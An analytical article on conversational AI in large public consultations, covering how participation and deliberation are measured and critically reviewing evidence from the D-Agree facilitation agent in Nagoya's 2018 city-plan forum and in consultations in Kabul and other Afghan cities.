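# Conversational AI in large public consultations and its effects on participation and deliberation

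## What AI does in a public consultation and how its effects are measured

In a public consultation, an authority asks the public for views before it makes a decision. A city may consult its residents on a bus route, or a ministry may consult the whole country on a draft law. Usually the authority publishes a question with some background, collects answers for a few weeks through a website, meetings or letters, and has its staff read them. Over the past decade, governments and researchers have used artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. Software now puts questions to participants, removes abusive posts, translates comments, sorts them into themes and drafts the summaries that officials read. Much of the newer software relies on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can classify, summarise and write it.

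The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, distinguishes three levels of citizen participation. The lowest is information, in which the government only tells people things. The highest is engagement, in which citizens help to set the agenda and work with officials throughout. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) describes the middle level, consultation, as a two-way relationship in which the authority defines the issue in advance, supplies relevant information, collects views and then tells people what came of them.

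Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, hear opposing ones and may revise their views. A consultation can happen without it. For example, ten thousand people can fill in a web form without reading each other's responses. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that a tally of such responses leaves out reflection, people justifying their views to each other, and changes of preference.

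### Why size is a problem

Facilitated discussions work best with about 6 to 12 people, according to studies the OECD reviewed, and organisers of deliberative assemblies usually split participants into groups of 6 to 8. Early pilots of a video platform at Stanford University pointed to a slightly higher range, 8 to 15, according to *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026). Part of the reason is that people have less time to speak in larger groups. If everyone speaks equally in an hour-long meeting, each person gets six minutes in a group of ten but only 36 seconds in a group of a hundred.

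France's Grand Débat National of 2019 is at the other end of the scale. The government launched it in response to the *gilets jaunes* ("yellow vests") protests and invited views on taxes, the environment, democracy and public services. A minister told parliament that the near-final count was 1,932,881 online contributions from 475,439 people, and 10,452 local meetings (Assemblée nationale, *Clôture du grand débat national*, 2019). Many of the online contributions were short. The website offered both quick questionnaires with closed questions and a longer form with unlimited space. In *Les déterminants locaux de la participation numérique au Grand débat national*, Bennani, Gandré and Monnery (2019) counted about 569,000 responses to the longer form, from 254,028 people.

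Even that smaller number is far more than staff can handle. To put 254,028 people into groups of ten, the government would have needed about 25,000 discussions, each with a facilitator. Reading responses also takes a lot of staff time. The OECD reports that in the United Kingdom, a consultation with 30,000 responses occupies 25 analysts for three months. At that rate, the long French contributions would have taken one analyst nearly 120 years, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because responses differ in length. The French prime minister presented a first synthesis about three weeks after the website closed.

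The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between including as many people as possible, giving each an equal voice, and having them think the matter through. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a mass vote achieves inclusion and equality but not deliberation. A structured assembly gives its members equal time to think but includes few people. Open online forums can let many people discuss an issue, but organised or well-resourced groups may dominate them.

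### One comment's route through a consultation

In a hypothetical example, a city plans to close the bus stop outside a care home. A resident whose mother lives there types "Don't close it" on the consultation website.

AI may act before a resident posts anything. A chatbot can explain the plan and the deadline, as the assistant Clara did on Madrid's participation website. A facilitation agent, which is software that joins a discussion to facilitate it, can ask her who uses the stop or raise a point nobody has mentioned. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built a facilitation agent that compares the conversation with a prepared list of arguments and posts a missing one, opening with "Have you considered". After such a prompt, the resident may add that half the passengers use walking frames, which improves her comment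 but also means the bot has influenced what she chose to say.

A filter then screens her post for spam and abuse. If she swore at the transport department, the filter may remove a sound argument along with the swearing. This screening is moderation, the enforcement of a discussion's rules. Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, separate moderation from facilitation, the broader work of helping a group discuss well, and note that other writers sometimes use the two words interchangeably.

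Machine translation lets officials and neighbours read what a participant writes in another language, such as Portuguese. The European Union used it to accept contributions in all 24 of its official languages during its Conference on the Future of Europe. Software can also turn speech into text. The Swiss city of Lugano used a tool with this feature to collect around 2,500 statements on self-driving vehicles.

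The software then groups the contributions. It may file her comment by topic or by its role in the argument, as in the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), which sorts contributions into issues, ideas, pros and cons. Opinion clustering instead groups participants by how similarly they vote on a set of statements. The label can affect who reads a comment, so if hers is filed under "bus timetables", the officials responsible for disability access may never see it.

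An LLM may then compress four hundred comments about buses into a paragraph, which may leave out the comments about walking frames. Enríquez and colleagues favour using AI here but warn that LLM-written summaries often underrepresent minority views. Finally, the city displays the result as a report, a map or a searchable archive. Some displays let readers go back to the original contributions. For example, a French public council put the proceedings of a citizens' convention on the end of life into a tool that answers questions with references to the videos and written records. The term "sense-making" covers grouping, summarising and displaying contributions.

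Small losses add up over the six steps. If each step kept the point of a comment intact 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 74% of comments would reach the official with their point intact. The 95% is invented, but for the same reason, testing one step alone will make the whole process look more accurate than it is.

The OECD and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) sort AI tools for public participation into nine applications. Six appear along a resident's route through a consultation: virtual assistance, facilitation, moderation, translation, transcription and sense-making. The other three are drafting information material, simulating the results of a policy (with pictures of a redesigned street, for instance), and building whole platforms for constructive discussion. The two organisations based these categories on 50 cases from 22 countries, in which sense-making,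 virtual assistance and translation were the most common applications. They collected the cases by desk research and state that the findings do not generalise to other uses of AI in participation. That caution matters because projects that went well are more likely to leave documents behind. The report is useful for learning what governments have tried, mostly in pilots or ad hoc, but much less useful as evidence that the tools work.

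### Four yardsticks

Participation covers how many people take part, who they are and how evenly they contribute. The "who" depends heavily on recruitment. Under open participation anyone may join, so those taking part select themselves; for a representative sample, organisers choose people so that the group resembles the population on chosen traits. The Grand Débat's website was open, and Bennani and colleagues found 769 contributors per 100,000 inhabitants in Paris against 161 in neighbouring Seine-Saint-Denis. Median living standards and the share of people with at least a school-leaving diploma were the main predictors. (They compared *départements*, so the result describes places and only indirectly persons.)

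The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is a common measure of how evenly people contribute. It adds up the differences between all pairs of participants and scales the sum so that 0 means everyone contributed equally, while values near 1 mean that one person in a large group contributed almost everything. If four people write five posts each, the coefficient is 0. If one writes 17 and the others write one each, it is 0.6, although the total is still 20. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) reports coefficients for discussions in Israeli parliamentary committees. One with five speakers had a coefficient of 0.20, and one with 24 speakers, none of whom spoke more than 15.8% of the words, had a coefficient of 0.40.

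Deliberation quality is harder to measure. It includes the reasons people give, the respect they show, whether their views change and how they rate the discussion afterwards. The standard measure of the first two is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Steenbergen and colleagues devised in 2003 for parliamentary debates. A coder scores each speech on seven categories: participation, the level of justification, its content (such as an appeal to the common good), respect for the groups a policy would help, respect for others' demands, respect for counterarguments, and efforts towards agreement. A speaker who says only "I'm against it" scores low on justification, and would score higher by giving a reason.

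Researchers increasingly let an LLM do the coding, which is cheap, but its reliability varies by measure. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two AI judges scored debates that another model had generated. Their agreement was 0.66 on respect but only 0.27 on justification, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also scored monologues slightly higher than debates on justification. That fits the objection in *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) that such scores measure how speakers talk but not whether they reason together. A high DQI is therefore better evidence when it is consistent with changes in participants' opinions and with their own ratings.

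Responsiveness is the degree to which an authority answers or acts on what participants said. A simple measure is the share of proposals for which the authority published a decision with a reason, whether or not it accepted them. Surveys measure only whether people expect a response. In the OECD's 2023 trust survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation, a lower share than in 2021. Better reading tools do not by themselves change this, and the OECD says AI cannot repair the disconnection between participation and decisions. A summary can even leave the authority freer to choose. After the Grand Débat, the political scientist Dimitri Courant argued in *Petit bilan du Grand Débat National* (2019) that the lack of any ranking hid the most widely supported proposals and left the government in control of what emerged.

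The last criterion is whether the process is fair and accountable, meaning that it treats people's contributions equally and that outsiders can check and challenge it. One measure of fairness is the gap in error rates between groups. If a filter wrongly removes 2 of every 100 acceptable comments in the majority language and 8 of every 100 in a minority language, the gap is six percentage points, which the average of the two rates, 5%, would not show. Someone has to be able to find the gap, which is why the Bertelsmann Stiftung wants governments to make their use of AI "transparent and contestable".

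In March 2019 the French deputy Stéphane Peu asked the government to open both the data and the code from the Grand débat so that citizens could repeat the analysis. In its reply, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Pour un traitement ouvert des données collectées lors du « Grand débat »* (2019), the government pointed to the online contributions and the reports of local meetings, which were already published as open data. It withheld the handwritten notebooks and letters because they contained personal details. It named the contractors and their software but did not promise to publish the code. It also denied that the analysis relied on AI, although the same reply described a contractor's deep-learning software. The OECD credits the analysis to a different tool, Arlequin AI. The two accounts may both be true, since several teams worked on the data, but a citizen would struggle to find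 out which program had processed a given comment.

An AI tool can improve one of these measures without improving the others, so reporting only one result can make it look more successful than it was. Vuk and colleagues tested their argument bot in two experiments with 1,786 and 2,611 people, who discussed the use of AI in health care for ten minutes in groups of four or five. In the first experiment, groups with the bot raised an average of 16.2 distinct arguments, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. The balance of comments between members did not change in either experiment. In the second, participants in most of the bot conditions rated the discussion as less representative.

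### Counting posts, and comparing with what

Organisers most often report the number of posts, because the website counts them automatically, but this number doesn't measure what the posts contribute. For example, two groups might discuss whether to keep a bus stop. One writes 30 posts, nearly all of them "agree" or "typical council". The other writes nine, in which one person mentions a care home, another gives the cost of keeping the stop, and a third proposes moving it fifty metres.

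Real data show the same separation between the amount of discussion and its quality. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Before a group discussion of a disputed policy, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that questioned them about their own view and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The average number of messages per person ranged from 8.55 to 9.20 across the conditions, which was not a significant difference. But groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the DQI than the video groups, which means that about 62% of them scored above the median video group. One reservation is that the LLM behind the chatbot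 also scored the transcripts, although the researchers checked its scores against another model and against human coders on 108 messages.

Li and colleagues could attribute the difference to the chatbot because they randomly assigned who got it. Without random assignment, the results may be confounded by something else that changed when the AI was introduced, or by existing differences between the people who used it and those who didn't. Suppose a city adds a facilitation agent to its forum in the second week and the posts double. If the mayor announced bus closures that same week, the city couldn't tell from the before-and-after figures how much of the increase was due to the agent. Letting residents choose whether to use the agent wouldn't solve the problem, because the keenest residents would probably choose it.

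The experiment also shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Between the start and the end of the study, participants who had used the chatbot moved by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale, while those who had watched the video moved by 0.79. Looking only at the chatbot users would make their change seem like an effect of the AI. Discussion changed people's minds about as much either way, but with the chatbot, more of the change came before the group met.

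The participants in the randomised study were paid volunteers who took part for half an hour, and no authority was waiting for their conclusions, so the study could not measure authorities' responsiveness. Real consultations seldom include a comparison group. Their evidence consists mostly of counts, such as the 1.9 million French contributions, and organisers' own estimates. For example, the consultation team in Cambridge, England, estimated that an AI tool had saved about half the time needed to analyse residents' comments.

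### The cost argument

The main argument for using AI in large consultations is economic. Citizens' assemblies typically seat 50 to 200 people, and deliberative polls a few hundred, because they need trained facilitators, careful sampling, venues and payments to participants. Enríquez and colleagues describe the resulting choice as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". They propose lowering the cost of each added participant. With one human facilitator for every ten people, a discussion among 10,000 needs a thousand facilitators. Software that prompts people to reflect, summarises what they wrote and moderates the discussion needs only more computing to serve more people, and they estimate that the price of running a model at a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

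That price leaves out the participants' own time. *Habermolt* (2026) raises the objection that people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and that a faster mediator does not shorten any of this. If 10,000 people spend two hours each, the total is 20,000 hours, whether a person or an AI runs the meeting. Enríquez and colleagues accept that deliberation is slow by nature and want AI to speed up access to information, not the thinking. If the authority intends to check the software's work and reply to participants, its own costs also grow with the number of people taking part.

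The argument also depends on the ten-thousandth participant getting as good a discussion as the tenth. Running thousands of small groups in parallel might achieve that, and the groups in both experiments were small. But someone would then have to combine the groups' conclusions, and whether the resident's point about walking frames is kept would again depend on the summariser.

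## An agent that posts in a city forum: D-Agree in Nagoya

An organiser can keep all participants in one online forum, rather than splitting them into thousands of small groups, and let software facilitate the discussion. Takayuki Ito's laboratory at the Nagoya Institute of Technology in Japan built D-Agree to do this. The laboratory's earlier forum, COLLAGREE, had human facilitators, who struggled with threads of more than a thousand opinions. *An Agent that Facilitates Crowd Discussion* (Ito, Hadfi and Suzuki, 2021) describes the agent that took over part of their work, and reports tests of it in a 2018 consultation by the city of Nagoya and in an experiment with students.

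### How the agent chooses a reply

The agent organises a discussion with IBIS, the scheme of issues, ideas, pros and cons that Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed in 1970. The discussion forms a tree with the main question at the root. Ideas for answering it branch off below, each with its own pros and cons. An idea can also raise a new issue, which starts another branch.

Ito and colleagues illustrate the process with traffic. One person posts "How can we solve congestion in Nagoya city?" and a neural classifier labels the post as an issue. A second person posts "How about introducing a traffic tax mechanism?" The classifier labels this as an idea, and the system links it to that issue. The idea has no arguments for or against it yet. One of the agent's rules applies to ideas with few pros, so the agent posts "What are the merits of this idea?" Suppose a third person answers that the tax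 would pay for more buses. The system would store that as a pro under the tax, and the next step would be to ask for cons.

The classifier is a BiLSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sentence both forwards and backwards. The team trained it on 38 hand-labelled sets of discussions, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.66 between annotators. About 88% of the links it drew between posts were correct. For finding issues, it had an F score above 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. These results may overstate how well the Nagoya version worked, because the developers' first account of the trial, *合意形成支援システムにおける自動ファシリテーションの検証* (Nishida, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2019), describes a different classifier. That system used Doc2vec, an older method that turns a whole text into a list of numbers.

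About 200 hand-written rules, which the team collated after consulting professional facilitators, then determine the reply. Each rule matches a type of post to a set of stock sentences. The agent picks one at random and sometimes fills in the participant's name. Unlike later LLM facilitators, it doesn't compose text, and it has no representation of what a traffic tax is. It therefore can't invent a fact about taxes, and an organiser can read every possible message before the forum opens. But it also can't ask who would pay the tax, whereas the bot that Vuk and colleagues built could post a specific argument that the group had missed.

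Stock sentences can also compromise the agent's neutrality. One stock reply to an idea begins "You are absolutely right" and asks who else supports it. The agent could send this reply both to a participant who proposed a traffic tax and to one who proposed abolishing all tolls. A human facilitator who told both participants they were right would soon lose the group's trust.

Many posts don't fit the scheme. The researchers labelled the Nagoya discussions and found that 349 of the 748 pieces of text that were not facilitation were not issues, ideas, pros or cons either. The agent responds to such posts with a generic message that fits almost anything.

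The software checks the forum every minute, and once participants have added three posts, it classifies the latest one and replies. A separate filter looks for sexual or violent posts. If it flags one, the system hides the entire thread, on the assumption that the rest will turn hostile too. A single offensive or wrongly flagged post can therefore hide everyone else's comments until a human facilitator or administrator restores the thread.

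### The consultation on the city plan

In 2018, Nagoya City (名古屋市) was drafting a comprehensive plan with measures for the five years from fiscal 2019 and a vision of the city around 2030. It put the draft's five themes on the forum, then called HAMAgree, from 1 November to 7 December. People discussed them for 30 days, then used the last week to "like" the ideas they supported. Anyone with an internet connection could take part, whatever their age or place of residence, according to the city's report on the forum, *大規模意見集約システム「HAMAgree（ハマグリー）」によるインターネット大討論会 実施報告*. Some of the "citizens" in the research papers may therefore have lived elsewhere.

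The developers counted 15,199 page views and 798 visitors, although their visitor log starts on the fifth day. In total, 157 people registered. Human facilitators led two themes, the agent led two, and both worked on the fifth. In theme 1, members of the Facilitators Association of Japan used their own methods, while the human facilitators in themes 2 and 5 followed IBIS.

| Theme | Facilitator | Participants' posts | Facilitators' posts | Ideas | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
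|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human rights and diversity | Human | 38 | 43 | 37 | 3.4 |
| 2. Childcare | Human | 35 | 21 | 29 | 3.4 |
| 3. Disaster prevention | Agent | 64 | 24 | 39 | 3.6 |
| 4. City environment | Agent | 52 | 18 | 27 | 3.2 |
| 5. Industry and global appeal | Both | 99 | 38 | 101 | 3.7 |

*D-Agree* (Ito, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020) presents one exchange as a success. A participant wrote that Nagoya needed to attract more interest worldwide. The agent labelled this an issue and posted a question about how to solve it. Someone suggested television advertising. The agent then posted a question about what that would require, and a participant proposed that the city work with television production companies. The second suggestion is more concrete than the first, but participants might have made it without the agent's question.

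### Whether the agent drew more posts

Ito and colleagues report 432 "submitted opinions". Facilitators wrote 144 of these (81 from humans and 63 from the agent), and participants wrote the other 288, fewer than two per registered person. The city's report gives the figure as 288. In theme 1, the facilitators wrote more than the participants.

The two agent-led themes drew 116 participant posts, and the two human-led themes drew 73. Ito and colleagues conclude that the agent encouraged people to post more. But each theme had a different topic, and the team did not assign facilitators to topics at random, so the comparison is confounded. They partly acknowledge this, writing that comparing the discussions was not their main aim because the themes were so different.

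The appendix to Nagoya City's finished plan (*資料編*) lists how many comments each theme drew at town meetings and in written submissions, which gives some idea of public interest in each. Childcare drew the most comments, 344, and human rights drew the fewest, 69, but the two themes drew almost the same number of posts on the forum. General interest in the topics therefore doesn't explain the forum's pattern, and this slightly strengthens the case for the agent.

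However, the forum probably had a different audience. Visits peaked on 7 November, when the organisers announced the forum at an event about AI. Eighteen of the 20 people who later answered the survey were men. In theme 5, which had the most posts, the most popular ideas were support for start-ups, a high-tech city and the use of information technology in local government. An audience like this might have preferred industry to childcare whoever was facilitating.

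The developers, Nishida and colleagues, suspected that curiosity about the AI had also prompted some of the posts, because the organisers had announced which themes it would facilitate. They listed this as a question for future work, and the 2021 paper's discussion of the post counts leaves it out. If curiosity was the cause, the effect would fade as people got used to such agents.

Publicity affected the number of posts. On 21 November, the organisers invited everyone to join at a set time and put a logo on the front page. The forum received 116 posts that day, including those by facilitators. That day and the forum's first two days account for 212 of the 432 posts.

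The agent-led themes had more posts but no more ideas. The researchers found 66 ideas in the two human-led themes and 66 in the two agent-led ones. With issues, pros and cons included, the totals were 118 for the human-led themes and 113 for the agent-led ones. These figures are confounded in the same way, but they are evidence against treating the 116 posts as a richer discussion.

The joint theme had the most posts and the most ideas. Ito and colleagues infer that humans and agents work best together, citing a ratio of ideas to facilitation messages of 281% in theme 5, against 27% in theme 1. But this ratio will be high whenever a facilitator writes little in a popular thread, whether or not the ideas were answers to the facilitator's messages. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since the agent posts only after participants do. Hourly numbers of facilitator and participant posts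 correlated at 0.88 to 0.93 in the three themes with the agent, compared with 0.21 and 0.42 in the themes with only human facilitators. With just one joint theme, it is impossible to separate the benefit of teamwork from the appeal of the topic.

The satisfaction scores, from 3.2 to 3.7, are equally weak evidence. According to the 2020 paper, 20 people responded, about one in eight of those registered. The agent-led themes got both the lowest score and the second-highest. Nishida and colleagues found no significant difference between the five themes and concluded that satisfaction was the same under humans and AI, but a survey of 20 people would detect only a large difference. The respondents gave a much higher score, 4.6, to being able to discuss the plan online at all.

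### The experiment with students

The team also ran a controlled comparison, in which they randomly divided graduate students from 22 Japanese universities into two groups of 10 or 11. Over three days, both groups discussed the same six topics in writing, for 45 or 60 minutes each. For every topic, one group had a human facilitator and the other had the agent, and the groups swapped between the two sessions each day. The students sat in one room but could not talk, used nicknames, and knew they had a facilitator but not whether it was the human or the agent. This design removes differences in topic and curiosity about the AI, the two main problems with the city forum.

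It also removed most of the difference in posts. Participants wrote an average of 119 posts per discussion with a human facilitator and 123 with the agent. The gap comes from one topic, child safety, on which the agent's group wrote 205 posts and the human's group 142. Over the other five topics, the groups with human facilitators wrote slightly more. The proportions of issues, ideas, pros and cons did not differ significantly.

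The results also show how much the topic can matter. Two 45-minute discussions about nature and farming averaged 128 posts, 68% more than the 76 averaged by two about raising Nagoya's standing in the world. The two pairs had the same mix of facilitators but took place on different days, so the topic may not be the only cause. This gap is larger than the one in the city forum, where agent-led themes had 59% more participant posts than human-led ones.

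The agent replied much faster than the human facilitators, on average 57.5 seconds after the last participant's post, compared with 377.5 seconds. It also posted more, with 33 messages per discussion against their 23.5. Both results follow largely from its settings. It checked for new posts every minute, while the human facilitators had to read several threads and think of something to write. The team set it to reply after every fifth post on the first day and every third post after that, and its share of all messages rose from 15% to about 26% after the change.

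The agent replied faster than the human facilitators, but it did not always elicit more from participants. It asked for downsides 41 times and received 22 replies, while the human facilitators asked 17 times and received 19. When the facilitator simply invited a response, 22 of the 27 replies to the agent were ideas, while the 25 replies to the humans were a fairly even mix of ideas, pros and cons. Ito and colleagues count this last result as evidence that the agent makes posts more diverse, but the replies to the human facilitators were more varied.

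The students' ratings are consistent with this. They rated the discussions equally good, at 3.68 out of 5 in both conditions, but rated the human facilitators higher than the agent for making it easy to post (3.98 against 3.45) and for being needed in the discussion (4.22 against 3.61). Ito and colleagues suggest that human facilitators have a greater effect in short discussions, and that the agent's rules limit its use of language. They had no long controlled discussion to test the first explanation.

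In the experiment, groups of about ten produced a similar amount and mix of discussion with the agent as with a human facilitator, and the agent replied about six times faster. That would be valuable to a city that can't afford facilitators around the clock. But the experiment does not show that the agent increases participation. Six pairs of discussions are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction, and there was no group without a facilitator for comparison.

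### What the city did with the results

After the discussion month, city staff condensed the posts into concrete ideas, and people voted on them with likes. The developers reported the results to the city, which published the three most popular ideas for each theme. Multilingual services got the most likes, with ten, followed by support for start-ups with nine. Several ideas made the list with five or six. These numbers are too small to show what Nagoya's residents wanted. The city's report contains no replies to the ideas.

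The city council adopted the plan with amendments in September 2019. The appendix describes the forum in one short paragraph under "other efforts". The count of 1,314 public comments excludes the forum's posts and covers only 747 comments from the town meetings and 567 written submissions. The town meetings were also much larger than the forum, with 1,455 people attending, 192 speaking and 232 handing in written comments.

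Ito and colleagues write that the city later analysed the forum's insights and used them in decisions and policies. They give no example, and neither the city's report nor the appendix links a measure in the plan to a forum post. The forum may still have influenced the plan, because staff had to read the discussions to summarise them and Ito himself sat on the plan's expert panel. But even if the plan includes one of the popular ideas, it may have come from elsewhere. For example, the city consulted foreign residents separately, and they could also have asked for multilingual services.

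The researchers also present the forum as a cheap way to reach younger people, because town meetings took place in the daytime and mostly attracted older residents. That is plausible, but nobody could check it for the 157 participants because registration recorded only an email address, a nickname, gender and home district, not age.

The city considered the system useful enough to try again, and in October and November 2022 it held a month-long discussion on D-Agree about living in, working in and visiting Nagoya. Nagoya City's *市政に関するオンラインディスカッション 実施報告*, the report on this second round, lists 286 participants, 91 of whom posted a total of 201 times. These figures combine three themes, so they may count some people more than once. AI facilitated the whole discussion, so this round offers no comparison with human facilitators. Nagoya City's *資料編* to the next comprehensive plan, published in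 2024, includes the discussion in its timeline of the drafting process. The forum was therefore one of the formal steps, but its inclusion is not evidence that the posts changed the plan. Ito's group also took D-Agree to Afghanistan, where it studied who spoke and under what conditions.

### When a facilitator should step in

D-Agree's agent bases its reply on the content of a post, but it decides when to reply only by counting posts. This works badly if the third post is a good answer that the group is about to take up, or if a quarrel starts with the first. In *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) studied when a facilitator should step in. They gathered discussions from online forums, debates, broadcasts and story-sharing groups, and cut them into excerpts of six comments. Ten people with experience in computational social science then judged whether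 each excerpt called for a facilitator to encourage good behaviour or discourage bad behaviour. They had trained for the task but were not professional facilitators. Removing malformed excerpts left 721.

Most of the ten preferred to stay out of most discussions, and they were more confident when they decided not to intervene than when they decided to. They often disagreed about the same excerpt. In one argument about the First World War, some wanted to reward the polite opening comments, while others wanted to calm the increasingly sharp exchange that followed.

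The team gave the same task to six open LLMs with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. These recommended intervening much more often. They tended to recommend encouragement in neutral conversations, such as one where people swapped anecdotes about jobs and education. In 36 cases, no human judge agreed with the majority of the models.

D-Agree's counter triggers one reply for every three posts, so the agent would also intervene more often than the human judges. It would reply about twice in a six-comment excerpt, where the judges would usually not intervene at all. Professional facilitators, however, made about a third of the comments in most of the original discussions, partly because facilitators of spoken conversations thank people and hand over turns. The students in Ito's experiment didn't seem to mind how often the agent posted. They rated its frequency 3.24 on a five-point scale and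 the human facilitators' 2.51, which Ito and colleagues take to mean that the agent's was about right.

Tsirmpas and colleagues then tested whether software could predict when real facilitators had spoken. The LLMs predicted either too many interventions or too few. One small model predicted an intervention almost every time, so it caught 99% of the real ones, but only 32% of the interventions it predicted were real. Another caught 11%. The researchers also trained ModernBERT, a smaller language model that classifies text but doesn't write it. It caught 56% of the real interventions, and 40% of the interventions it predicted were real.

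These figures suggest roughly how well D-Agree's rule would do. Because it counts posts without regard to content, it should be correct about as often as a model that always says yes, or around a third of the time. A trained classifier does slightly better, at 40%. The researchers attribute this low score partly to their data, where everything a facilitator said counts as facilitation, including remarks that any participant could have made.

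The results for LLMs apply to a narrow set of models. The team tested no proprietary systems, citing cost, privacy and reproducibility, and the models they did test are far weaker than the best available in 2026. The team also gave the models generic instructions without examples. A stronger model that could read the whole thread might show better judgement. The study measured agreement with human decisions, not whether discussions improved after an intervention.

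A fixed count still has the advantage of being easy for a city to check, because anyone can count the posts and confirm that the agent replied as often to critics of the plan as to supporters. With ModernBERT, organisers can instead raise or lower the probability threshold at which the model triggers an intervention. A higher threshold would mean fewer interruptions, but the agent would miss more of the moments when the group needed help.

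## D-Agree in Afghanistan: who spoke and under what conditions

In Nagoya, the online forum ran alongside in-person town meetings. In *Using Decision Support System to Enable Crowd Identify Neighborhood Issues*, Haqbeen, Sahab and colleagues (2021) gave two reasons for consulting Kabul's residents online instead. Residents usually discussed neighbourhood problems in mosques, at meetings that excluded women and religious minorities, and the government could not guarantee safety at large gatherings. Ito's group worked with Kabul's city government from 2019 and continued its research after the Taliban took power in August 2021. Four of its studies compare discussions with the agent to discussions without it, which the work in Nagoya did not do.

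### Urban policy in Kabul, 2020

The first study ran from 20 January to 18 March 2020. The municipality posted an invitation on its website and Facebook page, and 1,076 people registered, of whom 76 (7%) were women. They discussed how Kabul should adopt the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and how the city could involve its citizens more. The agent was active only in the second half of the study. Hadfi, Haqbeen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Argumentative Conversational Agents for Online Discussions* that they wanted people to start the discussion alone and the agent to learn from what participants wrote.

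Participants raised more issues and cons in the first half, and more ideas and pros in the second. According to the paper's abstract, the agent increased both ideas and issues, but the paper's results show that issues fell. Neither the abstract nor the results isolate the agent's effect, because people who have spent a month listing a city's problems may well turn to solutions without prompting.

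Hadfi and colleagues also report that participants became more responsive, with a total "responsiveness time" of 2,017 seconds without the agent and 381 with it. They calculated this for each day by averaging the gaps between consecutive posts. But that average depends only on the number of posts and the times of the first and last. If people post at 9:00, 9:10 and 17:00, the average gap is four hours, and moving the second post to 13:00 wouldn't change it. The measure therefore shows how densely people posted, not how quickly they answered each other.

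The municipality wanted ideas for its work on the development goals, but Hadfi and colleagues name no decision that it based on the discussion. The city kept using D-Agree after that. Its departments ran 306 discussions on the system between September 2019 and August 2021, with more than 15,000 participants and 71,000 opinions, according to *A Study on Conversational AI Platform for Participatory Democracy* (Haqbeen, 2022), a doctoral thesis from Ito's group. Haqbeen says only in general terms that the city used the results in its decisions and policies.

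In a separate consultation in May 2020, the city asked residents how well its 911 *gozars*, or neighbourhood units, were working, and 733 people joined, 124 of them women (17%). Each gozar has a representative, the *wakil*, whom the municipality used to appoint without consulting the public. Haqbeen and colleagues compared the residents' comments with a 2013 survey of wakils and found that the wakils viewed 16 of 18 neighbourhood functions more favourably than the residents did. They report that the municipality then decided to let residents elect their wakils.

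This is the clearest official response to any D-Agree discussion in either country, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers write only that the difference in views "perhaps" affected the policymakers. The survey of wakils was seven years old and covered only four of the city's 22 districts. The paper reports a decision to hold elections but no election, and the government that made the decision fell the following year.

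That consultation also had human facilitators, from the district offices and a group of urban experts. People replied to the agent and to the humans at almost the same rate, about 64%, but the content of their replies differed. Of the 139 points the software found in replies to the agent, 75 were ideas and none were issues. Replies to the humans contained 100 points, including 27 ideas and 18 issues. This difference is roughly what one would expect, because the agent's rules favoured requests for solutions and supporting arguments. It is also a reason for caution about the other studies, which use the number of ideas as a main measure of success.

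### Five cities, with the agent always second

The second study took place in January and February 2022, a few months after the change of government. Facebook advertisements invited people in Kabul, Herat, Mazar-i-Sharif, Kandahar and Jalalabad to discuss the opportunities and challenges of their own city, each in a separate forum. *Conversational AI as a Facilitator Improves Participant Engagement and Problem-Solving* (Sahab, Haqbeen and Ito, 2024) reports 749 participants. The team didn't ask them for personal details because it feared putting people off at a sensitive time. It guessed participants' sex from their nicknames and counted 614 men (82%), 116 women (15%) and 19 people whose names were unclear. These figures are rough, since a woman worried about attention could have picked a man's name.

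For 15 days people talked without the agent, and for the next 15 days the agent took part. Posts per person rose significantly overall, by about 0.3 standard deviations if the two periods had similar numbers of participants. Ideas, pros and cons per person also rose significantly, while issues did not. The results for individual cities were less uniform:

| City | Posts per person | Issues | Ideas | Pros | Cons |
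|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kabul | No significant rise | Slight fall | Significant rise | Slight rise | Significant rise |
| Herat | Significant rise | Slight rise | None without the agent, some with it | Significant rise | Significant rise |
| Mazar-i-Sharif | Significant rise | Significant rise | Significant rise | Significant rise | Significant rise |
| Kandahar | No significant rise | Slight fall | No significant rise | Significant rise | Slight rise |
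| Jalalabad | Significant rise | Slight rise | Significant rise | Significant rise | Slight rise |

The rise in pros in Kandahar is weaker evidence than it appears in the table, because the test of all four categories together found no significant difference there. In Kabul, three people wrote 105, 122 and 171 posts, while the average was 2.9. Sahab and colleagues repeated the analysis without these three and reached the same conclusions.

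The main weakness is that the period with the agent came second in every city. A new forum has almost nothing to reply to on its first day but two weeks of opinions by the start of its third week, so posts per person could rise for that reason alone. The forum also ranked participants by points, and the team promised certificates to the top three, so the keenest participants had a reason to post more as the end approached. News from the cities may also have changed what people wanted to discuss.

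Curiosity about the new agent may have drawn extra posts, as the developers suspected in Nagoya, so the comparison could overstate the agent's effect. But if interest in the forum itself was fading by the third week, the comparison would understate it. The figures aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

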